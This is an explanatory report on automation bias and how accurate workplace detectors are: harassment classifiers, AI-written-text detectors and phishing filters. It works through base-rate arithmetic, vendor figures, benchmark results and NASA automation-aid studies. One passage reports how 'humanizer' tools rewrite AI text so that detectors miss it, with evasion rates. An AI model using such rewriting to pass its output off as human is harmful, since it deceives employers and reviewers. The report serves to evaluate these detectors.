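# Automation bias and over-reliance on automated detection in the workplace

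## Automated detectors at work and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking carefully, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it under that name in aircraft cockpits. It also matters in offices, because many employers now use software to scan text from staff, applicants and outsiders, then leave a person to act on what it flags. This software, called a detector, scores each item and flags it when the score passes a set level. Most of these detectors are text classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "harassment" and "not harassment".

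Employers commonly use automated detectors in three ways. They scan staff emails, chats and meeting transcripts for harassment and other misconduct. They check job applications or commissioned writing with tools that estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote the text. And they filter incoming mail for phishing, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as using fake emails, messages or websites to trick people into giving away passwords and other sensitive data.

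These uses differ in how people can find out that a detector was wrong. A security team can usually establish whether a link in an email leads to a fake login page. Whether an AI model wrote a cover letter is also a matter of fact, but the text may carry no trace of how it was written. Harassment is harder to establish because so much depends on who is writing to whom and what has already passed between them. Even a formal complaint often fails to settle the matter. In the FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey findings*, which cover 984 firms overseen by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms did not uphold 47% of the bullying and harassment incidents reported between 2021 and 2023, though this doesn't mean that those complaints were false. Any claim that a harassment detector was right therefore depends partly on who made that judgment.

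### How many employers use them, and what they buy

In the United States, 55% of firms had software that monitors the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, compared with 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). TUAC is the committee that represents trade unions at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The figures come from an OECD survey that covered fifteen kinds of software. Between June and August 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, weighted the answers to make them representative.

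The survey has no separate count for harassment detection. Its 55% figure for American firms covers monitoring for any purpose, so a call centre checking whether its agents are polite to customers or a bank looking for insider dealing would count. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* points out that the software need not involve AI either. The survey may miss some monitoring, because a mid-level manager may not know what the compliance department has switched on. The 55% is probably best taken as a rough ceiling on the share of American firms running a harassment detector.

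In the European Union, 12% of workers report that their employer monitors their calls or emails, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. That is double the OECD's European figure, but the two don't really conflict. The OECD figure counts firms rather than workers, covers only four countries, and uses a narrower description, monitoring of content or tone.

Microsoft's *Communication compliance solution overview* describes a product with ready-made classifiers for discrimination, profanity, threats and targeted harassment. Smarsh and Global Relay sell newer tools, which HCAMag's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* covered in July 2026. These use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to assess tone, context and recurring patterns across thousands of conversations, whereas older filters matched keywords. Another vendor, Aware, received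 a burst of press coverage in February 2024. Headlines collected in the OECD's *AI-Powered Employee Surveillance Raises Privacy and Labor Rights Concerns* name Walmart, Delta and Starbucks among the companies using Aware's software on staff messages.

Automated workplace detectors are older than the current models. The Next Web's *Scientists developed #MeTooBots to fight workplace sexual harassment* (2020) described a detector from the Chicago firm NexLP that already had 50 corporate clients and sent whatever it flagged to the client's HR manager. NexLP's chief executive said it looked for anomalies in the language, frequency or timing of communication over several weeks. Outsiders could not tell what it counted as harassment.

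Detectors of AI-written text are usually separate services. A recruiter or editor pastes in a document and gets back a percentage or a label. Phishing filters mostly run inside the email system, where staff rarely notice them until a message goes missing.

Employers in the British financial sector discovered little misconduct through monitoring between 2021 and 2023. Half of all incidents came to light through grievances or similar formal processes. Surveillance tools detected 1% of incidents at insurers and insurance intermediaries, 6% at wholesale banks and 10% at wholesale brokers, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The FCA's 'Culture and non financial misconduct survey' results* (2024). The FCA cautions that firms probably intended these tools for other purposes, chiefly catching market abuse, and the data predate the language-model products now on sale. A dedicated harassment detector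 might do better. Still, at those firms, a lack of surveillance alerts was very weak evidence that no misconduct had occurred.

### One message, from text to decision

Suppose a sales manager messages a junior colleague on the company's chat system: "Dinner Thursday, just the two of us. I haven't decided yet who gets the Leeds account." The colleague has already turned the manager down twice, in person. The message contains no rude words, but it is harassment because the manager is using a work decision as leverage for a date. In another channel, somebody makes a joke worded as a death threat: "I will murder whoever booked this meeting for 8 a.m."

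The detector scores only text from the channels the employer connects to it. The colleague's two refusals took place face to face, so they are missing. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers, told HCAMag that these tools have no access to what happens in person. Even within the messages, he said, they lack the history of the relationship, so a manager joking with a close colleague can look like a bully.

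The classifier then gives each message a score, typically between 0 and 1, that rises the more the text resembles the examples of harassment the classifier learned from. The dinner message might get 0.4 and the joke 0.85. The detector flags any message that scores above a threshold, which the vendor or the employer chooses. The choice involves a trade-off, because a lower threshold catches more harassment but also flags more jokes. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector would flag the joke but not the dinner message.

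What happens to the joke now depends on the product and how the employer has set it up. In Microsoft's case, a message that matches one of the employer's policies produces an alert. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, people can act on the alert if they have an analyst or investigator role and the policy names them as reviewers. The employer can decide how much reaches them. In Microsoft's *Create and manage communication compliance policies*, the template for threats, discrimination and targeted harassment has a review percentage of 100%, while the one for sensitive information has 10%.

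According to Microsoft's *Communication compliance*, the tab for pending items groups the messages in a conversation that match a policy and leaves out the rest. The product also highlights the terms that triggered the match. This is a sensible way to save time, but a reviewer who opens the alert may see the word "murder" before seeing that six colleagues were also complaining about the meeting, and has to look for their messages.

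The reviewer can close the alert as a mistake or pass it on, and the employer then decides whether to talk to the writer, open an investigation, issue a warning or do nothing. But Roxanne Petraeus, who runs the compliance-training company Ethena, worries that an employer can't simply dismiss possible bullying once an AI system has reported it, so every flag creates work.

Nobody reviews the dinner message, because it fell below the detector's threshold and people review only the messages the detector flags. The harassment will come to light only if the colleague complains or somebody else notices.

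The other two uses involve fewer steps. With phishing, there is often no reviewer. The filter either holds an email back or delivers it, and if a phishing email is delivered, the employee it was meant to fool decides what to do with it. With AI-written text, the recruiter or editor who reads the score often makes the decision too, and usually has the full document, even when the detector doesn't flag it.

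### The four outcomes

With two messages and two possible responses from the detector, there are four ways things can turn out.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Dinner message (harassing)** | True positive: the reviewer gets a real case | False negative, or miss: a real case goes by |
| **Meeting message (harmless)** | False positive, or false alarm: the reviewer gets a joke | True negative: the joke goes by, as it should |

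In the example above, the detector managed to get both messages wrong.

Four measures describe how a detector performs over many messages, and people often confuse them because they are not all shares of the same group. Recall is the share of harassing messages that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harassing messages that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harassing. Reviewers see only flagged messages, so precision is the measure they experience.

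The fourth, the base rate, is the share of all messages that are real cases, and it depends on the workplace, not the detector. If the same detector is moved from a firm where harassment is common to one where it is rare, its precision falls because a larger share of its flags are false alarms, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. A buyer therefore can't tell from a vendor's low false positive rate alone how many of the flags will be worth reading.

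Here, a "false negative" means a real case that the detector missed, such as an AI-written application that passed as human-written. In research on hiring selection, the same term can mean a good candidate whom the employer rejected. If a detector wrongly flags an honest applicant's letter and the employer turns the applicant down, a selection researcher may therefore record a false negative, even though the detector's error was a false positive.

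### What people add to the detector's mistakes

Everything in the table is a mistake, or a success, of the software. Automation bias concerns what people do next.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s by two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois. Cockpits were filling up with systems that calculated routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and they wanted to know what happened to pilots' attention when the systems went wrong. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as looking at the alert panel instead of the instruments, which works fine most of the time. Their study, *Automation Bias*, put pilots through simulated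 flights that gave them chances to make these errors.

The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the detector did not flag it. For example, the junior colleague might tell HR, a little vaguely, that the manager has been making things uncomfortable. The HR officer finds no flags against the manager in the system and drops the matter without reading the chat. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation when better evidence was available. The reviewer makes this error by recommending a warning over the 8 a.m. joke without opening the rest of the conversation.

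The words "at hand" matter in that definition. A reviewer who reads the whole thread, asks the people involved and still gets it wrong has misjudged the case, but hasn't shown automation bias. AI-written text is a borderline case because a recruiter with a cover letter and a score of 92% may have nothing better to go on. But the recruiter could ask for earlier drafts or talk to the applicant, and probably should before rejecting anyone.

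Omission errors also look different in an office than in a cockpit. A pilot who trusts an alarm that hasn't sounded usually has other instruments in view that show the fault. The misconduct reviewer doesn't see the unflagged messages and could hardly read them all, so the person who makes the omission error will often be someone later in the process, like the HR officer above, who takes the lack of a flag to mean there was no misconduct.

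More recent definitions are broader than Mosier and Skitka's. In their chapter on human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". This fits commission errors well but omission errors less so, since someone who never looked has no contradictory information to discount. Their glossary requires only reliance "without sufficient scrutiny", so a reviewer who approves every flag unread is biased even when every flag is correct.

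Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Over-reliance is following the detector when it is wrong, whether by omission or by commission. A complacent reviewer can go months without over-relying on the detector if it makes no mistakes in that time.

Whether a reviewer is being complacent therefore depends on how accurate the detector is. Opening one conversation in fifty would be reckless if a third of the detector's flags were wrong, but might be reasonable if it almost never made mistakes. An employer can't tell which situation it is in without knowing the error rates. To's advice to HR departments was to treat the output as triage and to press vendors for false positive and false negative rates, ideally with outside verification, and for figures on how the tool performs across protected groups.

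## How accurate workplace text classifiers are

An employer that obtains error rates from its vendor still has to work out how they apply to its own messages. Where misconduct is rare, a detector with a false positive rate of only 0.1% can raise a dozen false alarms for every real case it finds.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and the base rate:

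precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all messages that the detector rightly flags. The bottom line adds the share that it wrongly flags. A similar formula covers the messages that nobody reviews:

share of unflagged messages that are real cases = ((1 − recall) × base rate) / ((1 − recall) × base rate + (1 − false positive rate) × (1 − base rate))

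Suppose a bank scans 5.5 million messages a day, one message in 10,000 (0.01%) is a real case of misconduct, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* reports that one global financial institution scans about that many messages a day and raises alerts on 0.1% of them. The misconduct rate is a guess from *AI-Enabled Supervision*, in which Jain, an engineer at Theta Lake, puts bad behaviour at "perhaps 0.01% of all emails". Theta Lake sells monitoring software to financial firms. The recall and false positive rate are hypothetical.

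| | Real cases | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 440 | 5,499 | 5,939 |
| **Not flagged** | 110 | 5,493,951 | 5,494,061 |
| **Total** | 550 | 5,499,450 | 5,500,000 |

Of the 5,939 messages the detector flags, 440 are real cases, so its precision is about 7%. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is about 99.9%. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 550 real cases. For this reason, Jain warns buyers to distrust any vendor that advertises accuracy.

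About one in 50,000 unflagged messages is a real case of misconduct, compared with one in 10,000 of all messages. The lack of a flag therefore makes misconduct five times less likely, but the rate among unflagged messages is low mostly because misconduct is rare. The 110 missed messages are still a fifth of all the real cases.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, the number the bank knows least about. If one message in 1,000 were a real case, the same detector would have a precision of 44%. At one in 100,000, the rate in Jain's worked example, precision would fall below 1%.

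The bank can also move the threshold. Here are two alternatives to the original setting, again with hypothetical error rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 1% | 495 | 55 | 54,995 | 0.9% |
| Original | 80% | 0.1% | 440 | 110 | 5,499 | 7.4% |
| Higher | 50% | 0.01% | 275 | 275 | 550 | 33% |

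Lowering the threshold finds 55 more cases, with about 900 extra false alarms for each. Raising it spares reviewers some 4,900 false alarms but misses 165 more cases. The right setting depends on how bad a missed case is compared with the time a false alarm takes and the suspicion it creates. In Jain's illustration, an analyst spends ten minutes on each false alarm. At that pace, the original setting would keep about 115 people busy full time. A bank with fewer reviewers has to look at each alert more briefly or accept more misses. Thousands of false alarms also make reviewers less attentive.

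### What firms and vendors report

A-Team Group, a financial-technology publisher, interviewed executives at 16 investment banks, brokerages, asset managers and hedge funds. According to A-Team Insight, the executives consistently put their "false positive rates" above 90%, with many in the high 90s and some at 99%. Saifr, which paid for the survey, sells AI compliance software and would benefit if older systems looked bad.

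Those percentages are the shares of alerts that were false, not false positive rates in the usual statistical sense, so precision is below 10%. A compliance officer at the hypothetical bank would report that 93% of alerts were false, while the vendor of the same detector could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1%. Anyone comparing two products has to check which figure each vendor is quoting.

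The high share of false alarms doesn't prove that the software is crude, although some of it evidently is. Many of the firms run systems five to ten years old that match words against a fixed list, and one respondent wanted to "delete all lexicons". Chat software makes the problem worse by creating a new message each time someone presses enter, so a short conversation can produce hundreds of records, nearly all of them harmless. The classifier may also receive a remark without the previous three lines that make it threatening.

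One firm told A-Team Insight that it had cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000, or by 98%, by tuning a large language model. This must have eased the reviewers' workload, but it may not have improved detection, because A-Team Insight doesn't report how many of the roughly 884,000 eliminated alerts were real cases.

Recall is harder for an employer to measure than precision or the false positive rate. Precision can be calculated from reviewers' decisions, and when misconduct is rare, the false positive rate is nearly the same as the share of messages flagged. Measuring recall requires finding misconduct the detector missed. At the hypothetical bank, a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages to find ten such cases. A firm could instead plant test messages or check the detector against cases revealed by complaints, but both methods cover only the kinds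 of misconduct somebody already thought of or reported.

These firms mostly monitor for breaches of financial rules. Many employers already have a Microsoft product that includes classifiers for harassment. Microsoft names false positive rates and recall on test data as two of the most important measures of its classifiers, but it publishes no value for either on its page about how the system works, and doesn't describe the test data there. It also counts "hits" and customer feedback as evidence of performance.

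The same page lists the classifiers' limits, including false positives, which affect the people who send messages, and false negatives, which affect administrators and recipients. The classifiers cover 12 languages. Their defence against deliberate misspelling covers swapping letters for numbers, and Microsoft plans to extend it in later releases. Investigators must review a message before anybody acts on it, and they can report misclassified items to Microsoft to improve the classifier. Since they mostly see flagged messages, this feedback will correct false positives far more often than false negatives. To catch false negatives, Microsoft suggests adding other conditions such as key phrases, and recipients can report Teams messages themselves.

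### Tests on indirect and unfamiliar abuse

Independent researchers have tested many classifiers for abusive language, though mostly on social media posts. Their results are particularly useful for understanding how classifiers handle abuse that contains no abusive words, like the sales manager's dinner invitation.

For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,745 hateful comments from existing collections in three progressively subtler ways. The first version presents the hostility as an argument and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. For example, it might state that groups which increase crime harm a community, then that a certain group has increased crime in the town. The second version replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The third adds disclaimers and insinuation, in the style of a real post.

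Across twelve systems, average recall was 77% on the original comments, 43% on the first rewrite, 33% on the second and 21% on the third. The three older classifiers, built only to detect hate speech, fell from 57% to 7%. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model, did much better but still fell from 92% to 50%.

Some of this drop comes from posts that people wouldn't call hateful either. When three annotators checked 500 cases, a majority could infer the hostile view in only 64% of the subtlest versions. But even if every correct flag had fallen within that 64%, average recall on those posts would be about 33%, less than half the rate for open hate. A bigger weakness is that the test contains only hateful text, so it can't measure false alarms, and a system that flagged everything would score 100%. Most of the twelve systems are also small models, much weaker than those a vendor could build on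 in late 2026.

Su and colleagues also told three of the models the unstated premise. One model's recall on the subtlest posts rose from 23% to 92%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. This is plausible, but the experiment makes the task much easier, because a premise such as "this group harms our community" is openly hostile. The more relevant lesson for workplace tools may be that missing context can account for a large part of the misses, since an employer's detector that sees one message at a time lacks that context.

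The closest public test to an office setting seems to be *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025), which used language models to classify sexist comments on GitHub, a site where software developers work on shared code. The model often missed sarcasm and subtle put-downs such as "nice try, leave coding to the pros". Its F1 score was 0.68 for sexual harassment and 0.75 for dismissive remarks. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is high only when both are. A score of 0.68 could mean that the model found about two thirds of the harassment and about two thirds of its flags were right. The score would probably be lower in ordinary use, since precision falls when harassment makes up a smaller share of the comments than it did in the test.

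Office chat is also unlike the text that many of these classifiers were trained on. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) cites earlier research in describing toxicity classifiers as brittle on unfamiliar kinds of text and too dependent on individual words. A classifier trained on insults between strangers online may miss hostility between colleagues who are polite on the surface, or flag a sales team that talks about killing the competition.

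When a detector has low recall on indirect abuse, the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a message was not harassment. Suppose a complaint leads HR to think there is a 50% chance that a particular message was harassment. If the detector would catch 80% of such messages, the lack of a flag should lower that chance to about 17%. If it would catch only 21%, as on the subtlest posts in *SoftHateBench*, the chance should fall only to about 44%.

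### How well detectors recognise AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are easier to test because researchers can be sure whether a person or a model wrote each passage. They take text from before the models existed and have a model write a counterpart. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, did this with 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models current in mid-2025 each wrote a matching set. The economists then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and a free one, RoBERTa, trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

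The following results use a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. The range in the last column runs from the easiest to the hardest of the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very little AI text because it flagged almost everything, including human writing. An employer who tried a free online tool on only a few chatbot-written letters might well think it accurate, because that test would not show how often the tool flags human writing.

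The detectors were also more accurate on longer texts. The résumés averaged about 790 words, and with a threshold tuned to résumés, none of the three commercial detectors missed an AI-written one or wrongly flagged more than 0.13% of the human ones. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4%, OriginalityAI 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%. Below 50 words, OriginalityAI rejected some passages as too short, and GPTZero missed a fifth of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pangram did better, but wrongly flagged 2.5% of very short restaurant reviews by people. Testing a full cover letter is therefore much safer than testing a two-line answer on an application form.

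For the results by genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate, a standard method called Youden's J. This gives each detector its best threshold by that measure, but an employer would need a large set of labelled texts to do the same. The method also treats one percentage point of recall as worth one percentage point of false positives. That may be reasonable for a recruiter who expects about half the letters to be AI-written, but it would make no sense at the hypothetical bank, where a point of recall is between five and six cases and a point of false positives is 55,000 false alarms.

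### Choosing a threshold with a policy cap

Jabarian and Imas propose that an organisation start from the error it can least tolerate. It first chooses a "policy cap", such as wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human writers. It then runs the detector on text known to be human-written and sets the threshold so that no more than 0.5% of that text scores above it. Finally, it runs the detector on AI-written text and measures how much the detector misses at that threshold. Applying the same cap to every detector lets the employer compare products whose scores have different meanings, without having to settle whether a score of 0.9 is a 90% probability.

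| Detector | AI passages missed with a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.71% at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9, which suggests that it scores nearly every passage close to 0 or 1. The human passages it got wrong scored as high as the AI ones, so no threshold could separate them. A buyer who raised the threshold to make GPTZero more cautious could not get the rate below 0.71% without stopping it from flagging anything.

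The sample size also limits how low a cap on false positives can be tested. Jabarian and Imas tried a cap of 0.01%, but a single error among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram made no errors in 1,992 trials at a threshold of 0.5, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials). At that rate, an employer with 10,000 honest applicants would falsely accuse about 15 of them.

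### Newer tests, on newer models and real applications

The human passages in that test came from public datasets, which the detectors' makers could have used for training. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, avoided this problem by using private documents that resemble job applications. These were 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. Applicants from 2020 to 2022 could not realistically have used ChatGPT, so almost any flag on their essays is a mistake.

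GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of those older essays as AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1%. Both tools have a "mixed" label for text they classify as partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed essays as flagged, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. GPTZero's rose to as much as 1.6% when they also counted its less confident labels.

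The chance of a false flag grows when one person submits several texts. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of essays, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an honest applicant gets at least one flag in five essays is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. For *p* = 2.8%, this is 13%. In 2022, Pangram actually flagged 11.9% of applicants at least once when mixed labels were included, and 0.5% with the stricter label. An employer who tests a cover letter, a work sample and three written answers, and treats any hint of AI as a flag, could wrongly suspect about one honest applicant in eight, even with one of the best detectors available.

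Isley and colleagues also cleaned the essays before testing them, removing headings, essay questions and leftover formatting. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. A recruiter who pastes in a whole application form may be testing the company's questions along with the applicant's answers.

By 2025, GPTZero was flagging 29% of essays with high confidence. If its false positive rate has stayed around 0.3%, only about one flag in a hundred is wrong. The share of wrong flags is this low because AI writing is common among the essays. The same kind of tool would overwhelm a bank with false alarms if it were looking for something rare. Nobody could measure how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed, because the true authorship of the newer essays is unknown.

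*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample and every text the researchers generated with recent models. In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published a far larger test, *Frontier models need only one text*, which used 36,427 documents from 24 existing collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1 detected 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 English documents known to be written by people. One of the authors works at Pangram Labs, but the other tests also indicate high accuracy.

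Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only the text and a prompt, did equally well, catching 97% and wrongly flagging one human document. This method would have worked poorly two years earlier. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. When the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude in May 2026 whether AI had written a prize-winning story, many people mocked the magazine. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months too early in using this method.

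The choice of model still matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a free-to-download model, wrongly flagged 14% of the fully human documents in the smaller sample. New text is also harder to classify. The leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram considered human, although some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

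### Edited text and disguised text

Most applicants who use AI probably write something themselves and ask a chatbot to improve it. Desai and colleagues found this kind of text the hardest to classify. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, the leading models were right 77% to 81% of the time. These figures depend on the definition of AI prose. The collections label a document as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

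*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the definition of AI-written text. The study had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the model had "refined" those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For refined abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference.

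Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the abstracts' prose and make it sound more human, with no restriction to grammar, so they go a bit far in describing the refined abstracts as honest editing that the detectors penalize. An employer has to decide what it forbids before any error rate means much. One that bans all AI help would count those flags as correct, while one that allows polishing would count them as false alarms. In the second case, the false positive rate among applicants who follow the rules could be far above the near-zero rates for untouched human text.

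Applicants can run AI-written text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas tried one called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught every AI-written résumé, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 69% of them, depending on which model wrote them. When Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts got past both detectors. A detector that resists one humanizer may therefore fail against another, so a vendor that claims its detector is robust should say which humanizer it was tested against and when.

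Disguising AI text may make it worse, though. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense, and the samples that Jabarian and Imas print are not encouraging. In one news story, the humanizer added a witness who doesn't appear in the earlier version and a sentence about training that barely makes sense. A recruiter who read a letter with errors like these might reject it without using a detector.

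### Free detectors and differences between groups of writers

Only a handful of commercial tools and the strongest general-purpose models perform well. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. They measured false positives on documents from 2018 to 2022, and the rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank. The 100% rate suggests that Log-rank's standard threshold was useless for this kind of writing, though the detector might still be of some use with another threshold.

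A false positive rate of zero isn't enough to recommend a detector. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) compared 16 mostly open detectors on 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written, and set each threshold so that 1% of human texts would be flagged. At that setting, Binoculars caught 1.4% of the AI texts, while the best detector, their own, caught 64%. Another detector, MAGE, ranked a random AI text above a random human one 91% of the time, almost as often as the top detector, but caught only 4% of AI texts at the 1% limit. A detector can therefore perform well on average but very poorly at the strict settings an employer would want. Creo and Ranganath add that published results often fail to hold up. Fast-DetectGPT's developers reported a score of 0.99 on the same kind of ranking measure, but later tests by others found 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, the last slightly worse than guessing.

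Park and colleagues tested manuscripts from a professional editing company that employs one of the researchers. A native-speaking editor had corrected each manuscript, so the researchers could compare the original and edited versions to see how style affected detection when the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. An applicant who pays for a proofreader can't know whether the edits will make a false accusation more or less likely, because the effect depends on the detector.

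That matters most for people writing in a second language. The best-known warning came in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of those essays but rarely flagged essays by native speakers. People still cite this result as if it described every detector. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero had no higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English-language test. Together with the near-zero error rates in the large tests, this is good evidence that the best detectors are now far better than those of 2023. It doesn't show that the free tools are reliable, and people applying to an elite master's programme probably write better English than many job applicants.

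Evidence about other groups is more limited. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the gap widened slightly, to 1.7% against 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but they could only guess who was autistic from the forum, and the detector is long obsolete. The study gives a reason to test current tools for the same problem, but it doesn't establish that they have it.

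Flag rates can also differ by subject. Among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues left untouched, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use more AI, or their prose may look more like a chatbot's. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which abstracts were written with AI.

Harassment classifiers' errors can depend on which groups a message mentions as well as on who wrote it. Research reviewed in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* found that classifiers disproportionately flag comments that mention marginalised groups. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes a similar weakness in large language models, whose toxicity scores for indirect abuse vary with the group mentioned. In a workplace, an employee who writes to a colleague about being gay, or about racism in the team, could therefore be more likely to be flagged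 for review than someone who never raises the subject. An overall false positive rate would not reveal this, so an employer would have to ask for the rate on such messages separately.

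## How people stop checking what a detector covers

Employers usually count on the person who reads a detector's output to catch its mistakes. Psychologists found in simulated flights that people often miss them even when checking would be easy. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes five studies of what people do when an automated aid goes wrong.

### An aid that was right 94% of the time

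In the main experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured marker. Four gauges drifted up and down, and when one entered a red zone the students had ten seconds to press the matching button. Half the students had an automated aid, which announced these events on the screen and told them which button to press.

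The students had to respond to 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Its announcements and its instructions were therefore each 94% reliable, but it handled only 88 events correctly. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
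|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3%, so the events were not hard to notice. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing at all, so these were real failures to notice. Students did even worse with the six wrong instructions. Only one student resisted them all, and 23% followed every one.

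On average, the students underrated the aid, so thinking too highly of it does not seem to explain their behavior. Afterwards, they estimated that it had announced 81% of the events and that 82% of its instructions had been right. An employer that warns its reviewers that the detector makes mistakes may therefore be telling them something they already believe.

Students who thought the aid was wrong more often followed fewer of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44, but this may only mean that students who caught the aid's mistakes counted more of them. One passage in the report describes the relationship the other way round, but the correlations in its table are negative. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges followed more of its wrong instructions, and this correlation was the strongest, at 0.66.

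### Whether the aid made people worse

The aid improved the students' overall performance by about five events in 100. Students with the aid got 11.2 more of the ordinary events right than those without it, but the aid harmed their judgement on the 12 events it mishandled. They missed 2.3 more of the unannounced events and made about 3.9 more errors where the aid gave a wrong instruction. By subtraction, students without the aid seem to have got nearly all of the wrong-instruction events right.

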